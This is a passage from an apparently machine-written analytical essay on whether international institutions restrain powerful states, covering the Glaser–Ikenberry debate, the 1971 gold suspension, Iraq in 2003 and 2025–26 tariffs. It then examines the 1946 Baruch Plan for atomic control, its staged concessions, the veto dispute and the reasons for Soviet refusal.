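He also points out that Britain and France rejected a chance to rely on binding. They wanted protection against a revived Germany even before the Soviet threat became clear. Some American officials, including the diplomat George Kennan, favoured a purely European organisation that would include West Germany and contain it. British and French leaders did not believe it could hold a recovered and rearmed Germany, so they insisted on American power. The same worry returned briefly after the Cold War, when Europe already had many more institutions.

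### The case that institutions do not restrain the strong

Glaser explains the reasoning behind Schweller's doubts about binding institutions. When a powerful state breaks an agreement, others become less willing to cooperate with it and may break rules themselves. If the stakes are high enough, the benefit of breaking the agreement can far outweigh these consequences. The consequences also come later than the benefit, so governments give them less weight.

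The objection fits into one line. Suppose breaking a rule brings the leader a gain of G now and costs it C in every later period. With the discount factor δ from the earlier example, the leader breaks the rule when

G > δC / (1 − δ).

If the leader's discount factor, δ, is 0.9, it keeps the rule as long as the gain from breaking it is worth less than nine periods of lost cooperation. A less patient government, with δ at 0.7, breaks the rule for a gain worth a little more than two periods. Institutions can raise C, the value the leader loses in each period without cooperation, but they cannot limit G, the gain from breaking the rule, which in a major war may be the leader's own survival.

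Glaser adds that binding is least reliable when the stakes are highest, which is when weak states most need reassurance. An ally wants to know whether the leader will fight a ruinous war on its behalf, or use force against it.

He reports three of Schweller's examples of the United States overriding its partners. In 1956 the Eisenhower administration refused to support Britain and France when they invaded Egypt to regain control of the Suez Canal. Despite the allies' opposition, the Kennedy administration adopted "flexible response", a plan to meet a Soviet attack with graduated force. The Nixon administration moved to normalise relations with China without consulting Japan, its main ally in the region.

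Glaser thinks these examples miss the core of Ikenberry's claim, because in none of them did the United States attack or coerce an ally that had counted on binding to protect it. Suez comes closer to such a case than Glaser suggests. Britain needed IMF money to defend the pound, and Washington opposed the help until Britain agreed to withdraw from Egypt. The United States thus used an institution that was supposed to restrain it as one of its best means of pressure. On flexible response, the allies did get something from consultation. The Kennedy administration was pressing for the new strategy by 1962, but NATO did not formally adopt it until 1967, in a version vague enough for all the remaining members to accept.

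Sceptics also have simpler explanations for why the allies cooperated. Glaser argues that the Soviet threat explains the basics of NATO's cohesion very well. Bargaining power explains much of the rest. Without threatening force, a strong state can get lopsided terms from a weaker state that needs protection by hinting that there may be no deal. At times during the Cold War, the United States threatened to leave the alliance or withdraw many of its troops to stop allies from acquiring nuclear weapons. American money provided similar leverage when western Europe could not pay for its imports.

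But the United States often failed to get what it wanted, even with these advantages. Glaser notes that it has complained for decades about how little its NATO partners spend on defence. He uses this as evidence against scholars who think the allies obey out of a sense of duty. It also counts against the view that American power alone settled matters inside the alliance.

### Ikenberry's answer

The Soviet threat and the institutions both pushed the allies together, so Ikenberry looks at the years after the threat disappeared. Balance-of-power theories predicted that NATO would weaken and that Japan and Germany would again compete with the United States. By the end of the 1990s neither had happened. NATO continued, although it had no obvious function at first. Few states were trying to organise a coalition against the United States, even though it led its nearest rival by a wider margin than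 any leading state in three centuries.

Ikenberry reports two realist explanations for why other states did not oppose the United States. It may have used its resources to win over potential opponents, or it may have been so strong that opposing it was pointless. Neither explanation depends on institutions. Glaser offers a third from defensive realism, the theory that states can often make themselves safer by holding back. On this view, cooperation between states can be explained without a special international order.

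NATO's survival is good evidence that its members found it useful, but much weaker evidence that it restrained the United States, because an institution can last for decades while its strongest member does as it likes. Members may stay for protection, or because leaving is difficult or they have no better alternative. Ikenberry's early argument tends to conflate durability with restraint. He writes that relations among the industrial democracies had become so deep that cheating either could not happen or would not matter. But if the order could survive cheating, its survival does not show that the leader did not cheat.

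Another answer he gives, which is easier to test, is that the states that stay powerful longest work through institutions, so a leader that acts alone should find its influence harder to maintain. On this view, the institutions need only make breaches harmful enough to the leader that a sensible government avoids most of them, not make every breach impossible.

In his later reflections on the book, which also discuss the rise of China, Ikenberry concedes that he overstated his original explanation of why the order continued after 1989. This matters because much of the case against the sceptics rested on that continuity.

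Glaser also questions whether the theory extends to rivals, since the Soviet Union belonged to none of the main Western institutions. The way they bound the United States to its allies therefore reveals little about how Washington and Moscow dealt with each other. The institutions may have reassured Soviet leaders at the end of the Cold War, as Ikenberry claims, but those leaders had no vote in them and no right to complain if the United States broke the rules.

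### Gold in 1971

The promise to exchange dollars for gold restrained the United States for as long as it could afford to keep it. American gold reserves fell from about $23 billion in 1957 to about $10 billion in 1971, while foreign governments accumulated dollar claims worth several times that. These governments could enforce the promise by exchanging their dollars, but Washington pressed its allies not to. West Germany depended on American protection, and in 1967, during talks over the cost of keeping American troops there, its central bank promised not to exchange its dollars for gold.

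On 15 August 1971 President Richard Nixon suspended the exchange of dollars for gold and put a 10 percent surcharge on imports, without negotiating either step with the IMF or the allies. In December the other leading economies agreed to new exchange rates, including a rise of about 17 percent in the yen and 14 percent in the German mark against the dollar, and Nixon dropped the surcharge. By March 1973 the main currencies no longer had fixed rates. In 1978 the IMF's members amended its rules to allow this.

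This case mostly supports the sceptics. The United States lost a lot of gold under the gold promise, but it dropped the promise when the cost became too high, and its unilateral pressure quickly won concessions. In Ikenberry's favour, the Nixon administration went back to its partners for a settlement and stayed in the IMF. The IMF then turned to lending and to reviewing its members' policies, and it has now existed longer without the gold promise than with it.

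### Iraq in 2003

Before invading Iraq, the Bush administration went to the United Nations Security Council. In November 2002 the council voted unanimously to give Iraq a final opportunity to disarm. The United States and Britain then sought a second resolution to support an invasion. They withdrew the draft when it became clear that it would not pass, and the invasion began on 20 March 2003 despite opposition from France and Germany.

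The Security Council could not stop the United States from invading Iraq in 2003, but acting without its approval made the war harder to fight and more expensive. Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops attack from its territory, which ruined the plan for a northern front. The United States also paid for most of the war itself, whereas other countries had paid about $54 billion of the estimated $61 billion cost of the 1991 Gulf War, which the council had authorised. Part of this difference came from the circumstances of 1991, when Iraq had just invaded Kuwait and the wealthy Gulf states had good reason to pay for Iraq's defeat.

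Scholars disagree about how the Iraq War bears on their theories. *Realism, Liberalism and the Iraq War* (Deudney and Ikenberry, 2017) disputes a realist view that the collapse of the Soviet Union left American foreign policy without external restraints and free to pursue liberal ambitions. Whichever side is right about the ambitions, the lack of restraint is a problem for the theory that institutions bind a leading state. Ikenberry can fairly reply that the bargain he describes was between the United States and other industrial democracies, and never included Iraq. But it did include France and Germany, and their objections did not change the American decision to go to war.

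### Tariffs and withdrawals in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the Trump administration used emergency powers to impose tariffs on imports from most of the world, including allies. The World Trade Organization, whose rules the administration ignored, could do little. Its appeals body had been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new members.

The US Supreme Court did more, striking down the emergency tariffs as unlawful in February 2026. 24 Chasa's *МВФ призова САЩ да намалят фискалния си дефицит*, a Bulgarian article based on a Reuters story, reports that the administration then used a provision of the Trade Act of 1974 to impose replacements. That provision limits tariffs to 15 percent and 150 days unless Congress extends them. The separation of powers restrained a president, as Ikenberry's argument about democracy would predict. But the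 judges enforced American law, which Congress can change, and no foreign government had a say in it.

American allies mostly adapted. In June 2025 NATO members promised to raise defence and related spending to 5 percent of national output by 2035. In July the European Union accepted American tariffs of 15 percent on most of its exports. Its members depended on the United States for protection, so they were reluctant to fight a trade war with it. The following January, Trump threatened Denmark and seven other European members of NATO with tariffs because they opposed his demand for Greenland, a Danish territory. This was a leader coercing its own allies, the case Glaser considered central. Trump dropped the threat within days, though it is hard to know whether the alliance, the financial markets or the prospect of European retaliation led him to do so.

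The administration has also left institutions. It gave notice to the World Health Organization in January 2025 and left a year later. The year's notice was the main legal obstacle to leaving, and it delayed the withdrawal but did not prevent it. In January 2026 Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 international bodies and agreements, including the UN convention on climate change.

The United States has stayed in the IMF and the World Bank. Fitzgerald (2026), in *US Treasury's Bessent repeats calls for IMF and World Bank to drop climate plans*, reports that the administration has pressed both to give up work on climate, gender and social issues. Treasury Secretary Bessent thought they were moving in the American direction, and he supported a "strong, quota-based" Fund. The Congressional Research Service's *China’s Role in the International Financial Institutions* still says the United States plays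 a critical leadership role in these bodies. The United States probably has a strong reason to stay because it has a veto and a large say in what both institutions do, whereas in the World Health Organization it had one vote among almost two hundred.

The post-1945 institutions' rules still allow some criticism of the United States. After its first annual review of the Trump administration's policies, in early 2026, the IMF said that the American current-account deficit was too large and that cutting the budget deficit was the best way to reduce it. The IMF forecast budget deficits of 7 to 8 percent of national output in the coming years, according to 24 Chasa, more than twice what Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was aiming for. The IMF can attach conditions to its loans, but the United States does not need a loan, so it can ignore the advice.

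In October 2026 Bessent asked the IMF to be tougher on other countries. According to *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026), he wanted it to examine how exchange rates and "non-market policies" cause global imbalances, and warned that it must speak up "or risk being sidelined". The Fund has lasted more than eighty years, and the United States, its largest member, still wants the Fund's judgements to influence other countries.

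## What the Baruch Plan offered, and in what order

The Soviet Union did not belong to most of the institutions that bound the United States to its allies, so American officials had to make it a separate offer about the bomb. In November 1945 Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada called for international control of atomic energy. In December the Soviet government agreed that a United Nations commission should study the subject, and the General Assembly created the commission in January 1946. American officials knew that the other members would expect them to propose a plan, but they did not yet have a detailed one.

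### An authority to run the dangerous plants

James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, gave the problem to a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, and the committee gave it to five consultants. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public power company. Three others were industrial executives, and the fifth was Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), Oppenheimer taught the others about atomic energy and then led the drafting.

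Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), which historians usually call the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, in about seven weeks. They rejected the simplest scheme, in which every country promises not to build bombs and inspectors check. A uranium mine looks much the same whether its owner wants electricity or weapons, so inspectors would have to judge the owner's intent. If only an international agency could lawfully mine uranium, inspectors would only have to find a mine that the agency did not own, because opening one would itself be a warning, or "red light".

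They therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority with a monopoly on everything that could lead directly to a bomb. It would mine and refine uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium. It would run the plants that enrich uranium and the reactors that make plutonium, and it alone would study atomic explosives. Countries could still do safer work under licence, such as using medical tracers and running small research reactors. The authority would also do its own research, because if it only policed others, it would soon know too little to recognise a new way of making a bomb.

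The authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among several countries. A government could still seize the ones on its own soil, but everyone would see it, and other countries would have plants nearby that they could use to respond. This comes close to a foreclosure guarantee, which removes the ability to break a promise as well as the wish to. No country could build a bomb quickly and in secret, although a determined one could still build one openly.

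### The hope placed in denaturing

The consultants wanted to leave as much of the nuclear industry as possible in national hands, so they relied on "denaturing", which meant mixing bomb material with another isotope of the same element. This would spoil the material as an explosive but leave it usable as reactor fuel. The two isotopes have the same chemical properties, so ordinary chemistry could not separate them. The consultants estimated that a country that diverted denatured fuel from a power reactor might need two or three years to turn it into a few weapons. On this basis they thought that private companies and governments could run about half of all nuclear power.

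They admitted that a country could remove the denaturant with enough effort, but the public took denaturing for a complete safeguard. In April General Groves, who sat on Acheson's committee, assembled twelve Manhattan Project scientists, including Oppenheimer, to correct this. Their statement appears in the Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). The scientists thought that building separation plants and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would take one to three years, or only some months if the plants already existed. They wrote that nobody should count on denaturing for even a year's warning unless inspectors could be reasonably sure that no such plants existed.

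Zaidi and Dafoe call the idea of denaturing highly speculative and say that history has not borne it out. Diluted uranium is useless for a bomb until someone enriches it again, but enrichment plants became much smaller and easier to hide than the ones at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Nobody found a satisfactory denaturant for plutonium. Without denaturing, the authority would have had to run far more of the industry or inspect it far more closely. Either would have meant more foreigners working inside the Soviet Union, which was already one of the hardest things to ask Stalin to accept.

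### What Baruch changed

In March 1946 Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American plan. Congress and conservatives trusted him, and Truman also gave him the power to shape the policy. Baruch said he would not be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report. He brought in friends and associates who knew little about atomic energy, and on 14 June he presented his own version in the speech known as *The Baruch Plan* (1946).

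Baruch's main addition was punishment for violations. The consultants had relied on early warning and said little about what should follow it. Baruch wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for possessing a bomb, seizing one of the authority's plants or obstructing its staff. He also insisted that no great power could use its veto in the UN Security Council to protect a violator.

Baruch was more accommodating to private business than the consultants, who had wanted the international authority to own and operate all uranium mining and refining. He asked for "dominion" over the ore but left the form of control open, and he wanted as little interference as possible with existing private and state arrangements. He also warned that the public had overestimated denaturing.

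Finally, Baruch set conditions for giving up the bomb. The consultants had left open when the United States would stop making bombs. Baruch proposed that it stop, and dispose of the bombs it had, once a control system was working effectively and the punishments were in place. This was more definite, but it added another condition that other countries had to meet first.

### Who would give up what, and when

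Both versions relied on staged concessions, in which each side gives things up one step at a time in an agreed order. Neither included a full timetable. The consultants described a sequence but left the dates to negotiation, and Baruch said the authority's charter should fix the stages or the means of moving between them. The table combines the consultants' steps with Baruch's conditions.

| Step | What the United States does | What the Soviet Union does | What each holds if the process stops there |
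|---|---|---|---|
| Talks in the UN commission | Discloses some theory and keeps the rest secret | Need not disclose anything | The United States has its monopoly and can go on making bombs. The Soviet programme may have saved some time |
| Treaty takes effect and the authority begins | Discloses most of its remaining science, accepts punishment without a veto, and keeps its bombs, plants and manufacturing methods | Accepts the authority and punishment without a veto | The American monopoly is intact. The Soviet Union knows more science but has accepted penalties that it cannot block |
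| Control of raw materials | Opens its ore supplies to the authority, and keeps its bombs and plants | Admits surveyors and places its uranium and thorium under the authority | The United States has its bombs and knows what ore the Soviet Union has. The Soviet Union has lost much of its secrecy |
| Transfer of production plants | Hands over its plants and shares its manufacturing methods, but may still have its existing bombs | Gives up the right to run such plants, and may receive one that belongs to the authority | The United States has bombs, experienced staff and plants on its soil. The Soviet Union has whatever the authority has built there |
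| End of national weapons | Disposes of its bombs, ends any remaining production and shares its knowledge of bomb design | Continues without bombs | No country lawfully owns a bomb, but Americans still have experience of making them |

The early American steps had some value. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might save as much as a year for a country that could otherwise build a bomb in five. The consultants also expected the authority to start keeping accounts of production at American plants in its early days. But a process that stopped in the middle would have left the United States armed and the Soviet Union unarmed. The consultants acknowledged this when they assured American readers that in a breakdown "we shall be in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". The State Department published this in March, so Soviet officials could read it too.

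Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, objected to the order in a letter to Truman dated 23 July. History Matters, a teaching website, describes him as one of the few liberal idealists in the cabinet. He wrote that the Soviet Union had only "two cards" in negotiations, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium. The United States had bombs, working factories, long-range bombers and bases around the world, yet it was asking the Soviet Union to show both cards at once and "telling her that after we have seen her cards we will decide" whether to go on playing.

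Zaidi and Dafoe similarly criticize the plan for a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could learn about Soviet resources and then abandon the process with little to lose. Baruch inherited the early survey, which they count among the features of his plan. The consultants had already called control of raw materials "the first job that the Authority must undertake". The survey was formally equal, since every member would have had to open its deposits, but it was unequal in practice because the United States had already turned its ore into bombs.

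The survey would also have been hard to undo. If the process broke down, the Soviet Union could take back its mines, but foreign surveyors would still know the mines' locations. The United States could not take back any scientific knowledge it had shared, either. But the Soviet Union would still need years to build a bomb from that knowledge, while American planners could use a map of Soviet mines at once.

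### Why Washington wanted controls first

The Americans defended this order out of the same fear of going first. If the United States destroyed its bombs and the Soviet Union then refused to admit inspectors, the Americans would have given up their main military advantage for nothing. Their army was demobilising rapidly while Soviet troops stayed in eastern Europe. *The Manhattan Project*, a history on the website atomicarchive.com, gives this imbalance as the reason the United States would not surrender its atomic deterrent without adequate controls.

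Baruch told the commission that a country giving up "winning weapons" needed "more than words to reassure it". He said countries had renounced weapons before without effective guarantees, and the method had failed. He also pointed out that the plan would create new dangers. Once the authority had built plants around the world, a country that seized one might produce a bomb within twelve months.

This is a good argument against destroying the bombs on the first day, but it does not show that their destruction had to come last. Stimson's proposal of September 1945 would have started by halting production. In December the State Department drafted a plan that kept the stages but allowed one to begin before the previous one was complete. Byrnes took this plan to Moscow but left out key passages about the stages. This upset Truman, and Byrnes later had to put them back. U.S. officials had considered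 looser arrangements and knew how much the order mattered.

The United States could also have made a stricter exchange by stopping bomb production on the day surveyors entered the Soviet Union, with the authority's accountants at the American plants to confirm it. It would have kept its existing bombs as insurance while each side gave up something the other could check. The consultants' plan left room for this, because they thought the timing affected only whether governments would accept the system, not whether it would work. Baruch left much less room, because he required controls to be effective before production stopped.

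### The argument over the veto

Baruch called punishment the heart of the security system. Under the UN Charter, the Security Council could not punish anyone unless all five permanent members agreed, so any of them could break the treaty and block the response. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, reported that five days after Baruch's speech the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks. The Soviet Union also insisted on keeping the veto.

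Several Americans thought Baruch had chosen the wrong issue. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann argued that if a great power broke the treaty, cooperation in the United Nations would already have collapsed, so the voting rules would hardly matter. Wallace similarly argued that any country that violated the treaty would free the others to do whatever they thought necessary, including going to war.

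Suppose inspectors found a secret Soviet bomb factory. With a veto, the Soviet Union would block action in the Security Council, and the United States and its allies would have to decide whether to attack anyway. Without a veto, the council could authorise the attack, but the same countries would have to fight the same army. The vote would make the war lawful but no less dangerous, and it would not persuade a government that was unwilling to fight.

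Baruch's critics were probably right about the Soviet Union, but his position has more merit in other cases. If a small country broke the rules under the protection of a great power, a binding decision might isolate that country before the great power had to choose whether to fight. He could also argue that governments would respond more quickly if they had agreed on the penalties in advance.

The dispute still did a good deal of damage. Baruch had told the public that the veto issue was essential, so he could not easily compromise on it afterwards. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that his own rhetoric may have trapped him. His public stance committed him to a demand on the Soviet Union, but Moscow had no comparable assurance that the United States would eventually give up its bombs.

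By December the American side had partly accepted its critics' reasoning. According to Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, the proposed treaty terms still banned a veto that would protect a "willful violator", but added that a grave violation might give rise to the right of self-defence. The UN Charter recognises that right, and countries can use it without a Security Council vote.

### What the United States did during the talks

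On 1 July 1946, seventeen days after Baruch's speech, the United States dropped an atomic bomb on a fleet of empty warships at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, and on 25 July it exploded a second one there under water. The navy wanted to know how its ships would fare against atomic weapons, and rivalry between the services was also a major reason for the tests. Soviet observers attended. The United States was publicly learning more about a weapon while offering to abolish it.

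Congress meanwhile made American knowledge harder to share. In February Truman (1946) had told Senator Brien McMahon that a new domestic atomic commission should be able to carry out international agreements "at once". The Atomic Energy Act, which he signed on 1 August, placed the programme under civilian control and provided that later international agreements would override it where they conflicted. But it prohibited sharing information on industrial uses with other countries until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed, which gave Congress another chance to block an agreement. The restriction applied even to Britain, which had helped to build the bomb.

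The United States kept making bombs, as its plan allowed. Zaidi and Dafoe put the stockpile at about seven bombs at the end of 1946, 13 at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948. Few officials knew how small it was. A January 1946 war plan called for 98 bombs against 17 Soviet cities, with another 98 in reserve. Truman was visibly shocked when he learned the real number in 1947.

On these figures, a halt throughout 1947 would have left the United States with about six fewer bombs. That would have been a small sacrifice to test Soviet intentions, but the people who might have proposed a halt did not know how few bombs it involved. The United States also could not easily have reassured Moscow by revealing how small its stockpile was. Doing so would have weakened a threat on which its own strategy relied, and Soviet leaders might not have believed the figure.

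### How long officials expected the monopoly to last

Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, had advised Stimson in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. Groves's estimates varied, but from November 1945 he usually said twenty years. The consultants covered both views by writing that the situation would have "changed profoundly" in five to twenty years. Acheson's committee, which included Bush, Conant and Groves, seriously doubted that any country besides Britain and Canada could manage a five-year programme.

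Groves was confident partly because he was trying to buy up the world's uranium. In December 1945 he claimed that the American and British purchasing agency controlled 97 percent of the world's output. He believed that the Soviet Union had only poor ore and would need a revolution in extraction methods to use it quickly. Because the buying effort was secret, hardly anyone could check his reasoning. Secrecy rules had already stifled Bush, Conant and the physicist Leo Szilard when they argued that the Soviet Union could find better ore.

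Groves's estimate carried great weight in Washington. Zaidi and Dafoe trace Truman's belief in a long monopoly, as of early 1946, directly to him. The war plan Pincher assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency still thought the Soviet Union would most probably have its first bomb in mid-1953. The public erred in the other direction. In October 1947 about 60 percent of Americans surveyed thought the Soviet Union was already making bombs in quantity.

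The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima and a little over three years after Baruch's speech. Bush and Conant's estimate had been nearly right. An official who expected the American monopoly to last twenty years could see little harm in holding out for better terms.

The American consultants expected their system to take "a period of years" to reach full operation. If it had taken more than three, the Soviet Union would have waited longer for the United States to disarm than it actually took to build its own bomb.

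### Whether Baruch and Truman meant it

The consultants who designed the plan seem to have been sincere. Zaidi and Dafoe find every indication that they believed it could work, and the consultants themselves describe starting with little hope and gradually persuading one another. Completing the plan would also have required the United States to give up its monopoly, its legal right to make bombs and its control of factories it had built at enormous expense. A government that wanted only propaganda could have offered to give up less.

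Zaidi and Dafoe report that historians now think Baruch was only weakly committed to international control, if at all. He and his associates thought their proposal was the most the United States could safely offer, and preferred no agreement to a weaker one because they expected American superiority to last for decades. The historian Shane Maddock goes further and describes a view of the plan as an obvious propaganda ploy. During the negotiations, Baruch watched even small changes in public support for his proposals and wanted the Soviet Union to be blamed if the talks failed.

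Some of Baruch's actions suggest a more serious purpose. According to a note to Admiral Leahy's reply to him, in May 1946 Baruch had asked seven senior officers for their views on international control and on how to outlaw war. In his speech he said he hoped that an agreement on the bomb would lead to controls on other weapons. He may well have believed in his plan, and believed even more firmly that he should not bargain over it.

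Truman's interest in an agreement was real at first but did not last. His February letter to McMahon shows him preparing American law for one. By mid-1946, Soviet conduct in Iran and pressure on Turkey had persuaded him that concessions would not work. In July he told Baruch that the United States should not throw away its gun until it was sure others could not arm against it. This was consistent with the published plan, which did not require the United States to disarm first, but it gave Baruch no reason to look for a compromise.

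Truman's treatment of Wallace is weaker evidence than it may seem. He had asked his cabinet for memoranda on foreign policy, and in a note kept by the Truman Library (1946) he wrote that he had told his staff Wallace had sent him "a great political document". He demanded Wallace's resignation on 20 September, after Wallace had publicly attacked the administration's policy toward the Soviet Union. Wallace and Baruch then quarrelled over the atomic plan. According to the notes to *Telephone Message from Bernard Baruch for Eleanor Roosevelt*, Baruch called Wallace's reading of the plan "misinformation or complete distortion", and Wallace replied that Baruch's inflexibility had caused the deadlock. A president can dismiss a disloyal minister without giving up on a treaty, but after this nobody in the cabinet was likely to argue for changing the order of the stages.

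Even if the United States was completely sincere in 1946, it could not guarantee the last step. The Senate would have had to approve the treaty, and Baruch said openly that the offer was subject to American constitutional processes. Acheson's committee had written that the government would decide when to stop making bombs in light of "all the facts of the world situation". Truman could not promise how a later president or Congress would interpret those facts, and the Soviet Union would have disclosed its resources long before it found out.

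Soviet leaders also had little evidence of American motives. The United States would have kept making bombs until controls were working, whether or not it intended to disarm afterward. Postponing the Bikini tests until the commission had finished its work would have been a visible sign of restraint and required little sacrifice. Truman did postpone them by about six weeks that spring, but the official reason was that members of Congress wanted to watch.

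### The vote of 30 December 1946

Baruch pressed for a decision before the end of the year, when three of the commission's twelve members were due to leave. On 30 December the commission voted ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, to adopt a report based on the American terms. Truman called the result "a tribute to the fairness of our proposal" in his letter accepting Baruch's resignation.

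The terms put the commission in charge of supervising the transition and deciding when each stage was complete. Seven of the nine members who were staying on, including the United States, had just voted for the American plan. The vote did not oblige the Soviet Union to sign a treaty, and Moscow still had its veto when the commission's report went to the Security Council.

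## Why the Soviet Union refused the American offers

The physicist Igor Kurchatov and his team started the Soviet Union's first nuclear reactor in a Moscow laboratory on 25 December 1946. Soviet diplomats in New York were still arguing about who should control reactors, and the UN commission voted five days later.

Stalin may have believed that the United States would never give up its bombs. He may have thought the terms were bad even if Washington honored them, or feared what foreign inspectors would learn. Or he may have wanted a bomb whatever Washington offered. A better offer could have addressed only some of these reasons, and the surviving Soviet evidence does not clearly show which of them he had.

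### Stalin's decision to build a bomb

The Soviet Union had run a small atomic project since 1942. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin put it under a special committee led by Lavrenty Beria, the head of the interior ministry. David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (Wilson Center, 2020), which draws on documents from Stalin's archive, calls the result a crash programme. In January 1946 Stalin told Kurchatov to work on a large scale and not to look for cheap methods. The country had just lost more than twenty million people in the war, but its programme cost more in absolute terms than the American one, according to an estimate by the historian Vladislav Zubok that Zaidi and Dafoe cite.

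Stalin did not seem to fear the bomb's destructive power or an arms race, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, who draw on the historians Holloway, Zubok, Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko. He thought his scientists could catch up and that a large army would compensate until they did. Groves expected a long American monopoly, so the two sides' forecasts may have been too far apart for any deal, as in the worked example.

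Soviet spies also made the first American concessions less valuable. The United States proposed to share theory well before manufacturing methods. But Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had already passed secrets to Moscow, and the Soviet secret police had printed 30,000 translated copies of the Smyth Report, the official American account of the project. In 1946 Soviet engineers were struggling to build a reactor and to separate uranium on a large scale, so they most needed the industrial knowledge that the American plan withheld until later.

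### The Gromyko plan

Andrei Gromyko presented the Soviet alternative on 19 June 1946. Governments would sign a convention banning the production, possession and use of atomic weapons, and would destroy existing bombs within three months after it took effect. According to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's office for scientific information, Gromyko wanted countries to consider how to enforce the convention only after it was in operation. One UN committee would organise the exchange of scientific information and another would see that members kept the agreement. Both would answer to the Security Council, where the veto would still apply.

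Baruch wanted the Soviet Union to open its territory while the United States kept its bombs. Gromyko's plan reversed this order, requiring the United States to destroy its bombs while Soviet territory stayed closed. If the Soviet process had stopped after three months, the United States would have lost its atomic arsenal and learned nothing about Soviet mines or laboratories. Soviet scientists could have continued their work in secret, and the Red Army would still have been the largest force in Europe.

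The penalties were weak as well. The plan called a violation a crime against humanity but left each country to set the punishment in its own laws. Courts that Stalin controlled would therefore have tried any Soviet official who built a bomb on his orders.

Historians cited by Zaidi and Dafoe think Moscow did not expect Washington to accept its proposal, and made it for propaganda and perhaps to learn more about the American programme. But the Soviet position changed over the next two years. On 12 October 1946 Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, wrote to Beria and Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister. He complained of a "passive defense" and warned that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose any kind of verification. Later that month Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. In November Molotov proposed adding permanent control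 and special inspection bodies to the Soviet position, and Stalin agreed within two days.

These bodies would still have been part of the Security Council system. In June 1947 Gromyko described them in more detail, proposing that an international commission periodically inspect mines and plants that remained under national control. Time reported that the new plan was "cut from old cloth", because he still wanted the ban to come before the controls. By October 1948 Moscow was willing to have both take effect together. But the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* includes a directive to the Soviet delegation from the following month, which treated quotas on atomic production as useless without a ban on the weapons.

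Holloway does not think this shows that Stalin wanted an agreement. Stalin also wanted to stop the United States from gaining politically from its monopoly, so it made sense to criticise the American plan and offer a coherent alternative. Soviet diplomats would probably have made many of the same changes whether they were bargaining seriously or only trying to look reasonable.

### Doubts about the American promise

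In its first detailed attack on the Baruch Plan, the Soviet newspaper Pravda asked why the United States should keep making bombs through most of the transition. Molotov told the General Assembly in October 1946 that the plan was meant to preserve the American monopoly. Both statements were propaganda, but a government that really doubted the American promise would have said much the same.

Gromyko gave a more direct account some forty years later, when he said that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". Even this is weak evidence, since it is a diplomat's memory of a secretive ruler's reasoning. In the same passage, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

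American conduct outside the talks had also given Moscow reason to distrust the offers. Truman abruptly cancelled lend-lease to the Soviet Union as well as Britain in 1945, and Zubok suggests that this and similar policies strengthened the Soviet officials who preferred to rely on their country's power alone. Truman therefore had little goodwill when he asked Stalin to trust a promise that the United States would carry out only after other countries had carried out theirs.

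Better terms could have reduced this doubt. If the United States had stopped production at the start, or placed some of its bombs under international seal, Stalin could have checked that it had done so before he revealed anything important. But the Americans would still have known how to make bombs under any terms, so he would have had to rely on them not to start again.

### Terms that were poor even if kept

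Even if Stalin had been certain that the United States would carry out every step, an international authority would still have owned the dangerous plants on Soviet soil, controlled Soviet uranium and decided how much atomic energy the country could produce. The Soviet Union could count on about six votes in a General Assembly of more than fifty members, and on two of the twelve votes in the atomic commission. In 1946 Skobeltsyn wrote that any controlling organisation would "in reality" probably be American.

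This fear explains two consistent Soviet demands. Moscow wanted the atomic commission to report to the Security Council, where it had a veto, and it wanted the veto to cover atomic matters. Stalin had reason to value the veto in peacetime, even if it was useless against war, as Acheson and Lippmann thought. Without it, a majority might use ordinary decisions about mines, licences and power stations to hold back the Soviet economy. Gromyko made a similar objection in March 1947, telling the Security Council that the American plan would allow unlimited interference in a country's economic life.

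The completed bargain would have been much better for Moscow militarily, because it would have removed the weapon American planners relied on to offset the Red Army, which still had 175 divisions after demobilising. The Soviet objection to the final terms is therefore stronger on economic independence than on security.

Negotiators could have improved these terms by guaranteeing each country a share of atomic power, or by leaving the plants in national ownership under inspection, as Moscow proposed in 1947. The second idea was plausible, since international inspectors now check nationally owned plants in many countries under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. But that treaty let the five countries that already had bombs keep them. The American consultants had also rejected national ownership because it would require judging each country's intent, so every concession to Soviet ownership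 would have required more foreigners to look more closely at Soviet industry.

### Inspectors as a danger in themselves

A government that intends to keep an agreement may still refuse inspectors, because they will see more than the agreement covers. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this the transparency–security trade-off. In their model, one state may secretly arm, and another may inspect it and respond by attacking or building up its own weapons. The inspected state must reveal enough to show that it is not cheating, but not so much that the other state gains by breaking the deal and using what it has learned.

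The first of these requirements can be written as

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

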